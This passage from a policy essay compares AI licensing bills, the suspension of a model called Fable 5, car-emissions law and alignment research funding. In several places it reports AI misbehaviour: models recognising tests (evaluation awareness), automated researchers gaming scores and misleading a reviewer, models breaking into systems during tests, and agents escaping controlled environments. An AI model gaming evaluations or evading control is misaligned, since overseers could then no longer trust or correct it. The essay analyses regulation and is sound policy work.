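The case also differs from the pattern in American food law, where bans lasted if people had a substitute. Fable 5's users could switch to Opus 4.8 or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the ban still ended in under three weeks. One likely reason is that the Commerce Department could lift the ban with a letter, whereas courts had held that only Congress could relax the Delaney clause. The department did not have to meet a standard to block the model or to approve it.

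A weaker version of Ball's argument is more convincing. Without a standard, a developer can't prepare the evidence or predict the government's decision. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the model was still withdrawn three days after its release. The next developer can learn from this episode to repair a reported bypass quickly and promise to cooperate, but not how many bypasses the government will tolerate or how serious they can be.

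Ball also argued that developers learn what safety requires from real use. Nobody could have designed modern cybersecurity when software was new, he wrote, and Anthropic needed data from large numbers of users to improve its safeguards without making them too restrictive. The suspension supports his point about restrictiveness. While the model was unavailable to the public, Anthropic was able to build a classifier that stops the Amazon technique because researchers had told it exactly what to fix. But the classifier now blocks ordinary programmers' harmless requests more often, and the company can measure and reduce that harm mainly by watching the model in use.

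Experience with misalignment would be harder to collect this way. Users complain when a model refuses a harmless request, but they may not notice when it sabotages their work. If the harm is large enough, the first observation comes too late. A limited release to vetted partners is a reasonable compromise, since it provides some experience while putting fewer people at risk. Ball objects that it leaves the most powerful technology with organisations that are already powerful. OpenAI's Altman made a similar complaint. He said that extensive testing was "not a bad idea" but that he did not like "the government picking the customers".

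### The framework nobody outside has seen

Ball also doubted that the government would make its standard public once it had one, and so far he has been right. The agencies finished their testing framework by the 1 August deadline. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the framework's contents. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August.

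In September the framework was still confidential. CBS News noted that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether one took place. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and that the process had been "productive". Details of the Astra review would have revealed a lot about the new system, but outsiders don't know what the government tested, what it found or whether it asked for changes before the release.

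There is some reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since publishing them would help developers train their models for the tests and might show attackers which abilities the government fears most. These reasons are much weaker for hiding what happens to a model that exceeds the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which already do classified work and take no money from AI developers, carry out independent assessments, with the agencies keeping the final decision. It also calls for published criteria for who counts as a trusted partner.

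CAISI might have been the obvious body to set an open standard, but its role has shrunk. The June order gave the NSA and other security agencies the lead in testing, and days later officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing research and had no permanent director. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

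The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring more attention and money.

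By November Trump had also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science and technology advisers. Neither step establishes the requirements a model must meet. In September Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but his administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

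### Whether a statute would be better

The Cato Institute opposes formal licensing but concludes that the informal system is worse. It expects any agency with the power to approve AI models to become too close to the industry and to punish companies that politicians dislike. But an agency that Congress creates has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks and give public reasons that a company can challenge. Cato finds almost none of this in the Fable case, where Anthropic got its model back through private negotiations.

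The danger of favouritism was real. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When the export controls came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as further proof that the department had been right to drop the company. This doesn't show that the Commerce Department acted out of spite, and the request to OpenAI suggests that officials worried about more than one developer. But without a standard or published reasons, nobody can rule out spite. A company might also give in to an unreasonable demand because it fears another letter.

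The informal system is fast. The government intervened three days after the release and settled the matter in less than three weeks, far less time than the FDA takes to review a new drug. A law could keep much of that speed by allowing an emergency suspension of, say, 14 days, after which the agency would have to publish its reasons or let the model return. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process, and Anthropic has called for a law under which the government could block unsafe releases.

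For misuse, such a law could require outside testing of the safeguards before release, a repair within a fixed number of days after somebody reports a serious bypass, and restricted access until the repair works. Officials would need an agreed scale of severity, and Anthropic has published an early draft of one with five levels. The lowest level is for a bypass that gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer, and by Anthropic's own account the Amazon finding would belong there. Congress would therefore want somebody other than the developer to do the scoring. It would also have to decide whether "existing tools" should include last month's models, because if they did, the permitted level of danger would rise with every release.

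The same rule would work badly for misalignment. After a jailbreak, the developer can repeat the attack on the repaired safeguards to see whether it still succeeds. Repeating a test on a model that was caught sabotaging its work is much less informative, because the model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently (evaluation awareness).

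## Approval bills in Congress, 2025–2026: who must prove what

The shutdown of Fable 5 strengthened the case for a statute. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the June directive a de facto licensing regime and argued that the country urgently needs federal legislation. Members of Congress, Anthropic and several campaign groups have drafted such legislation, but none of it is law yet. No federal law required a risk evaluation before release when Hamza Chaudhry wrote the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026.

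Suppose Alder has a new model, too capable for Alder to argue that it is unable to cause serious harm. Alder and outside testers have looked hard for misalignment and found none, but the model's reasoning shows that it sometimes recognises when it is being tested. A well-informed observer might put the chance that it is misaligned at 10%. Whether Alder could release it would depend on which of these bills Congress passed.

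Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler followed with the American AI Security Act in November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Outside Congress, Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June and later turned it into a draft bill, described in the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The table also includes the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition and which Tegmark defended against Ball.

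| Text | What it covers | Who has to show what | Standard | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The developer supplies information and the Energy Department runs tests | None for the results | Release |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Models trained with at least 10^25 operations, plus a ban on superintelligence | The developer needs approval | For a new department to write | No release |
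| AI Threat Prevention Act | Systems that could, for example, enable cyberattacks or help build weapons | Independent testers examine the system first | Testing before use, and a ban on the most dangerous systems | Depends on whether a system has to pass |
| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The Commerce Department must show danger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Release |
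| Anthropic's framework | Models above 10^25 operations from large developers | The developer must complete an evaluation, and an agency must show a violation | Significant risk of catastrophe, as found by the developer or its evaluator | Release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | The Commerce Department must persuade a judge | Near-term risk of a catastrophe | Release |
| American AI Security Act | Foundation models under Commerce Department rules | The developer gives access and the NSA reviews | The NSA's recommendations | Release if the NSA misses its deadline |
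| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Nobody in particular | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | No development |

### Taking part without passing

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill resembles a licensing law in that it forbids a developer to deploy a covered model without complying with the bill, but no test result blocks deployment. Section 4 requires only that the developer take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and give the department what it needs, which may include code, training data and weights. The department then gives the developer a report on the risks and recommends ways to contain them, but the bill does not require the developer to follow the recommendations.

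A developer therefore has to take part in the tests but doesn't have to pass them. Alder could release its model even if the department had caught the model sabotaging its work. The bill does not define when participation is complete, so the department might delay a release by continuing to ask for more material. A developer that released a model in violation of the bill would be fined at least $1 million a day.

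The bill broadly defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 120 words when its operator asked for 100. The definition does little harm while the bill has no pass mark and the department is only collecting data, but it would keep every existing chatbot off the market if it became a condition for release.

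The programme is meant to supply evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence threatens everyone, welcomed this approach in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), but regretted that the bill requires no disclosure before training or internal use. The programme's classified tests might help a little with Alder's problem, since developers could not train a model on them, though a model could still detect that an unfamiliar test looks artificial.

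### Texts that start from "no"

The Sanders–Casar bill would first pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered model, or deploy one that was not yet on the market.

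Alder would have to wait for the pause to end, whatever its test results. Taken literally, the ban on modifying models would even stop Alder from retraining this one to fix a fault. After the pause, Alder would need authorisation as a developer and approval for the model (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). Sanders and Casar promise "clear rules and model review processes" but do not specify what evidence approval would require. Alder could probably get approval if the department accepted clean tests and good monitoring, but not if it demanded proof of alignment.

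An administrative decision would end the pause, so nobody would have to solve alignment first. The department could issue undemanding rules and let development resume. But a president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts unfilled. Alder would then have to wait for the federal government, as a Californian utility that wants to build a reactor does.

The ban on superintelligence is permanent and makes no exception for a system proven safe. Its definition narrowed during September. In the sponsors' first summary, the ban covered systems whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people across a broad range of domains or tasks. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports that the bill as introduced covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.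 A model that equals professionals at many kinds of office work but surpasses them at few would meet only the first definition. Both definitions concern ability, so evidence of alignment would not be a defense for a developer accused of building a superintelligence. The developer would have to argue that the system lacks the abilities in the definition.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, is less absolute. Its prohibition would end once there was enough scientific consensus and public support, but it does not specify who would decide whether these conditions hold. If 70% of AI researchers thought superintelligence could be controlled and 30% expected a catastrophe, each side could claim the text supports it. Officials would have to choose which scientists to believe, as under the Kalkar standard. Alder's clean tests might persuade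 some researchers, but they would not lift the prohibition on their own. If Alder's model isn't a superintelligence, the statement does not restrict it.

The institute's new proposal targets AI closer to what exists today. The AI Threat Prevention Act would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys a dangerous system, which would also address METR's worry about models inside the companies that built them. Testers have already examined Alder's model, so Alder could release it if the act only requires testing, but might not be able to if the model also has to pass. In earlier recommendations to the Senate, the Future of Life Institute said that developers should have to prove a system is suitable for release and that accredited auditors should be able to prohibit a release. If the new act works that way, an auditor who took seriously the model's recognition that it was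 being tested could prohibit its release.

Model legislation from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, would instead have independent auditors certify that sufficient safeguards exist to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. An honest auditor could not certify that Alder's model is aligned, but might certify that monitoring and restrictions would contain it if it were not.

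Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, and Marcus counts him as a supporter of testing before release. Such a body could write the requirements that most of these bills lack. Alder's chances would depend on those requirements and on whether the law treated an inconclusive test as a failure.

### Texts that start from "yes"

The FRONTIER Act would weigh benefits against risks, as the FDA does, but would not by default keep a model off the market until it is approved. The largest developers, those that over three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI, would have to hire a licensed outside assessor. At least every six months, the assessor would report on whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk. The assessment would include models that the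 developer uses only internally.

Suppose Alder's model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and the catastrophe to be avoided would cost $1 trillion. The benefits exceed the expected loss if the chance of the catastrophe is below 2%. With a 10% chance that the model is misaligned, the result depends on how likely a misaligned model would be to cause the catastrophe. An assessor who puts this at 5% gets an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.05 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, and is satisfied. One who puts it at 30% gets $30 billion and objects. No existing test can determine which assessor is right, and Alder chooses whom to hire.

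Alder could release its model in either case. The bill sets no penalty for releasing a model against an assessor's advice, although later regulations could make some corrections mandatory. The secretary of commerce could stop the model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model evades its developer's control.

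The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. It would last at most 45 days, and if the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order would last up to 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 135 days before the secretary had to justify it again, unless a court intervened.

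The secretary would have little evidence to present against Alder's model, because nobody has seen it misbehave. If a model's recognising that it is being tested were adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophe, Commerce could suspend every model that does this, including GPT-6 Astra.

However, an assessor would have good reason to mention the problem. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction. This might lead assessors to report frankly, or to protect themselves by listing every conceivable doubt, which would give the government little useful information.

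The bill would also make parts of the Fable episode harder to repeat. Any order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and Commerce would have to publish final orders and its reasons, with redactions where necessary. This process would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the limit applies only to actions on that ground, so an agency that cited a smaller danger or a different concern could argue that its other powers were unaffected. That reading would give officials more freedom to stop a model over a minor risk than over a major one, which would be odd.

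Anthropic's framework treats missing evidence differently from inconclusive evidence. It offers policymakers several options, and in one of them an agency could act on four kinds of violation:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The outside evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
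4. The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

Anthropic suggests that the agency might be barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Birch would be in violation because it has run no tests, while Alder, whose evaluators had enough time and access and found nothing, would not be. Even if Alder's evaluator wrote, as Apollo did about Astra, that the good results were not substantial evidence either way, Alder could still release the model, because that is not a finding of significant risk. The agency could try to argue that the evaluator had lacked access to something it needed, but more access would not necessarily make the tests harder for the model to recognise.

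The draft bill gives the government less power to block models. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm. That harm would have to be on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act and arise from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. On this description, a missing evaluation would no longer be a reason to block a release. Birch would break the law by not testing, but it could keep selling its model. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in such a rule, and after June it also had reason to fear what officials might do with a looser one.

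The American AI Security Act comes closer to a licence. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before release, and the agency would have 30 days to review it, which could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, much as under the 1938 drug law. The reviewers would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Alder would have to deal with any such risks they found, but the review does not appear to cover misalignment, so the doubt about the tests would not stop the release.

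Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act addresses emergencies after a model is in use. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after an incident. Alder could release its model if it had a working switch. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others, so it is doubtful whether it would cover the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it.

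### Which mistake to risk

People who want the default to be "no" base their case, as Akash does, on the difference between reversible and irreversible mistakes. Alder can apply again next year, but it may be impossible to withdraw a model that has escaped control. Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy called it unreasonable to bet the world's future on every developer always behaving responsibly. Some people inside the companies agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the Sanders–Casar bill because superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong".

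This argument is particularly strong for misalignment. A misaligned model that behaves well until it has something to gain would give no warning, unlike a leaking chemical tank, where waiting for imminent danger makes sense because inspectors can measure the leak. By the time officials could prove the danger was imminent, an order to switch the model off might come too late. If Alder can sell its model without resolving the doubt, it has little reason to test further, just as drug companies had little reason to finish their confirmatory trials.

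Opponents answer that a standard nobody can meet gives officials too much power. If no applicant can prove its model safe, an official can truthfully cite the lack of proof to refuse a company he dislikes, then approve a friendlier one by calling equally weak evidence good enough. The Defense Department's quarrel with Anthropic is a reason to take this worry seriously. To limit such favoritism, Anthropic suggests making the agency go to court, holding equally capable models to the same standards, and forbidding decisions on grounds unrelated to a model's capabilities and test results.

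Those remedies don't require approval by default. Congress could put the burden of proof on developers and still let a rejected applicant appeal to a judge, who would ask whether the authority had approved a similar model on similar evidence. Appeals would make favouritism harder, but they would do less about the other fear, that an approval rule would halt progress in the field. An authority that refused every applicant would be consistent and so win every appeal, and the judge couldn't provide a method for verifying alignment.

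The Standard reports that critics of a pause also warn it would make the United States less competitive. Sanders and Casar want international agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence from appearing elsewhere, but their domestic ban would not wait for other countries to agree. A default of "yes" avoids both the freeze and this competitive risk, but it relies on the government to find evidence that Alder's own testers could not. That may be reasonable for misuse, since the NSA can test a model's hacking skills itself. For misalignment, the 10% doubt would keep the model off the market under a default of "no" but not under a default of "yes".

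The American AI Security Act suggests a way to combine the two defaults. Congress could require approval but set a deadline after which a developer may proceed, with a longer deadline, or none, for models above a higher threshold of danger. The authority would then have to spend its time on the most dangerous models. A deadline only guards against slow officials, so the law also needs to specify what happens if reviewers finish on time and still cannot tell whether a model is aligned.

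### Where the bills stand

Congress has moved slowly. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. The Senate version of the Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493, went to the same committee a year later, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Oversight Committee. The Los Angeles Times said the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. The American AI Security Act is before the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. Anthropic's bill was still an early, private draft in November.

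Senate negotiators have been working on another draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The duty of care would treat Alder much as the final version of California's SB 1047 would have. The power to block models would matter more, and its effect would depend on whether the government had to prove that a model was unsafe.

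In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the pending oversight bills, citing AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. President Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight, and his June order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The order does not bind Congress, but he could veto a bill that contradicts it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

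The November elections gave the Democrats control of the House from January 2027. Bills that have not passed by 3 January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors of the superintelligence bill, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. Lieu, who won the fourth-highest Democratic post in the House on 18 November, hopes to pass his shutdown bill before the old Congress ends. He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

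So far Democrats have disagreed with the FRONTIER Act mainly over whether it should override state laws. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers on matters such as transparency and outside audits. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would override only state laws that protect the public less well than the federal rules, but the text was still not out a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. If the bill became law with that revision, a state could require proof of safety before release even though the federal government did not.

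## Whether legal demand produces the missing science: car emissions and alignment research

Max Tegmark would tell a company without a convincing safety case to come back when it has one. Supporters of a strict licensing rule can argue that the wait would be short, because developers with billions at stake would then pay for the research that verification needs. Economists call a law "technology-forcing" when it demands something an industry cannot yet do. The think tank Equitable Growth (2016) describes the Clean Air Act of 1970 as probably the most famous American example.

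### The 90% cuts

During the 1960s, federal law limited car emissions only as far as existing technology allowed, and the technology improved slowly. According to Live Science, the engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter, which burns pollutants in the exhaust, by the late 1950s, but carmakers did not install it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest manufacturers of conspiring to delay emission controls, and they settled the case.

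In December 1970 Congress required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by the 1975 model year, and required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Senator Howard Baker insisted that companies cut pollution faster than existing technology allowed, National Geographic reports. The industry called the cuts technically impossible, according to EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter*. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a collection of industry predictions about regulation, quotes Lee Iacocca of Ford warning that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

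The EPA set the limits and the test procedure within six months. A car could emit at most 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and had to stay within those limits for 50,000 miles. Congress had also allowed the EPA to postpone the 1975 limits once, for one year, which Baker called a "realistic escape hatch". The EPA could do this if manufacturers had tried in good faith, effective technology was unavailable, a study by the National Academy of Sciences did not indicate otherwise, and the public interest required it.

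Five manufacturers asked for the extra year in 1972. Of the 500 test cars for which the EPA had data, only one met the limits, and none had covered 50,000 miles. The academy concluded that the technology was not yet available. William Ruckelshaus, who headed the EPA, refused the extension anyway because he predicted that the cars would comply in time. His staff estimated each car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. For Ford's cars they used a factor of about 0.8, which implies that the cars became cleaner with age, whereas the academy had used 2.5. A car that emits 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles would pass under the first factor, at 0.24 grams, and fail under the second, at 0.75.

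Four of the companies sued. In February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the EPA in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. Leventhal (1973), who wrote the opinion, held that the companies had to produce the test data because they possessed it, and that they had done so. The EPA then had to show that its prediction was reliable enough to outweigh their data, and it had not. Leventhal set the standard of proof by comparing the possible mistakes. Wrongly refusing an extension could disrupt an industry that about one in seven American jobs depended on, while wrongly granting one would probably cause only modest extra pollution.

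The opinion also explains why officials could not simply wait and relax the limits if the industry failed. Everyone knew that the government would never shut down car production, so a last-minute change would excuse the slowest company. It would also hurt the company that had prepared best, probably Ford, because cleaner cars then cost more and performed worse. An AI law could create the same problem if one developer gave up some capability to make its model easier to verify and the government then relaxed the rule for its competitors.

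Ruckelshaus granted the extension in April 1973 but imposed interim limits. His decision, printed in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), gives these figures in grams per mile:

| Cars | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| No emission controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| Federal limit for 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 |
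| Interim limit for 1975 models | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim limit for 1975 models in California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 models | 0.41 | 3.4 |

By then General Motors had driven six cars for 50,000 miles. Three met the original limits and two came close. Ruckelshaus now worried mainly about mass production, because no company had ever made converters by the million. The California limits would require converters on about a tenth of the country's new cars, so manufacturers could learn from their mistakes before the whole industry depended on the device. He gave weight to warnings from two makers of converter parts, since a delay would hurt them financially.

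Manufacturers fitted converters to most 1975 models. The government postponed the full limits again, and Congress eventually set the deadline at 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide. In 1977 Congress also loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides, which the first converters did little to remove. The companies missed the original deadline, as they had predicted, but they were wrong that the law would stop them making cars.

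### Why it worked for cars and not for nuclear waste

The EPA says that its standards "directly sparked" the development of technologies such as the catalytic converter. This slightly overstates the agency's role, since Houdry's catalytic converter was more than ten years old when the law passed. Congress made companies turn a known device into a durable, affordable product, which is easier than making a scientific discovery.

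Success in cutting car emissions was easy to measure, because a laboratory could run a car on a test stand and measure the grams of pollutant coming out of the tailpipe. Similarly, the randomised trial existed before Congress required drug companies to prove that their drugs worked. No comparable test exists for alignment, so a law that required verified alignment would also require someone to invent the test.

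Suppliers such as Engelhard and Corning could make money by solving the problem, and the law let them try because it limited emissions without specifying a device. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, which made Mazdas, planned to sell cars with new types of engine that, without a converter, could reduce emissions further than conventional engines seemed able to. It is harder for an industry to call a limit impossible when a competitor is about to sell a product that meets it.

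Finally, the government could postpone the deadline without giving up the goal. Ruckelshaus could choose 1.5 grams as a step between 3.0 and 0.41 because all three were on the same scale. An authority that wanted an interim standard for alignment would have no such scale.

California's condition for new nuclear plants had almost none of these features. The utilities it blocked could not open a federal disposal site for nuclear waste. The federal government could, but it lost little when California went without new reactors. No private supplier could solve the problem and sell the solution directly to a utility. The utilities could also keep earning money from other power plants, whereas carmakers that failed to comply would have had no new cars to sell.

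Like the car law, a strict AI rule would put pressure on the companies best placed to do the research. The government could enforce it more credibly than the car law, because a developer whose next model is blocked can still sell its current one. But for the same reason, each developer would face less pressure than carmakers did.

### Who pays for alignment research now

In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, with over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The other backers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, charities, and public bodies in Canada and Australia (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition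 to safeguard AI development*).

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million and says recipients can also get computing power and advice from the institute's researchers. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports that more than 800 applicants competed in the first round. About one in 13 succeeded, which suggests that money limits the amount of research, although some of the rejected proposals may have been weak.

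The fund supports work on two questions set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. A licensing authority would ask a slightly different question, which is how to tell whether a finished model is one that does not try. Some projects may help answer it, but the grants are less than a year old, too recent to judge by their results. The government promised a second round for summer 2026. AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

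The companies pledged the money without any legal duty to contribute. One of the UK government's own stated reasons was that progress on alignment would increase trust in AI and help people adopt it. Developers also do their own alignment research, some of which now helps them meet the EU's duty to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods, but a duty to use the best methods gives them only a modest reason to invent better ones.

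A strict licence would give developers a far larger incentive. If a developer expects its next model to earn $10 billion a year, getting approval one month earlier would be worth more than $800 million, over 20 times the Alignment Project's total funding. Nobody knows whether that much money would produce a way to verify alignment, because no government has yet made release depend on one. But it would attract more people to the problem, including suppliers hoping to sell a method to every developer.

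### Ten failures with a score

AI could also do more of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train other models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Researchers had already built public tests for all ten.

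For each failure, five copies of Claude read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and saw the score, then tried again for up to two days. The score was the fraction by which the method closed the gap between the model's starting result and a perfect one, so improving from 60% to 90% closed three quarters of the gap. The researchers combined the scores from several tests with a geometric mean, which rewards methods that do well on all of them. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and 5% on another would get √(0.8 × 0.05), or 20%.

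The methods worked for all ten failures, including on a test Claude had not seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and Claude took 6.4 hours on average to beat it.

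Anthropic reports that on deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. This exaggerates the difference, because the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while Claude could choose the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison.

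The study is encouraging for laws that limit known, measurable failures. If Congress required developers to halve the rate of deception on an agreed set of tests, they could probably comply quickly, much as carmakers could once they had a numerical target. But the study offers little evidence on how to verify alignment in general. Chen and colleagues point out that automated researchers have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only when a model works on its own for days, because each experiment would take much longer.

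In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet's training closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, while the version that Anthropic released closed 72%. This is impressive, but Sonnet was improving scores on the same auditing tool that produced the final figures, so the result shows less about behaviour outside that tool.

### Evidence that only looks good

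A developer that needs evidence of alignment to get a licence has a reason to produce convincing evidence, whether or not its model is aligned. Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, even without a licence at stake. In 26 of them, Claude resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which it described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer or built training data that imitated the test. A company could bias its results less openly by searching hard for errors only when a test went badly.

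*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even without sabotage by the AI, automated alignment research can fail in two ways: the researchers may find no solution and know it, or they may produce a compelling safety assessment with serious errors that nobody has noticed. The second is more dangerous because people would then trust the model. A strict licence makes this worse, since a developer that admits it has no solution is refused, while one with a convincing but flawed assessment is approved.

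Companies have gamed even the exhaust test. In 2015 the EPA revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official test and turn on their full emission controls only during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust of cars in ordinary traffic. Alignment has no equally direct check. Anthropic found that its models had broken into real systems during misconfigured tests, and admitted that its audits before release had not warned it of such severe misalignment. It says that designing tests that represent how a model behaves in real use is an open research problem.

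An authority could reduce the danger by checking whether developers' tests work. Suppose it secretly trains 40 models, gives 20 of them a hidden bad habit, and asks a developer to find out which. If the developer's method identifies 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one of the others, it can detect at least some hidden habits. A developer couldn't achieve that result with a well-written report alone. But planted habits may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own in training, especially if a misaligned model is trying to hide them.

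The authority could also reward partial progress. The safety case based on debate divides the problem into four claims that researchers can investigate separately, so a developer could get credit for establishing one without claiming to have established all four. A legislature could also require developers to fund independent researchers, who would have no model waiting for approval, instead of demanding that developers produce the proof themselves. A levy of 0.1% on one company's annual revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project has awarded so far.

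### Research on models that nobody may release

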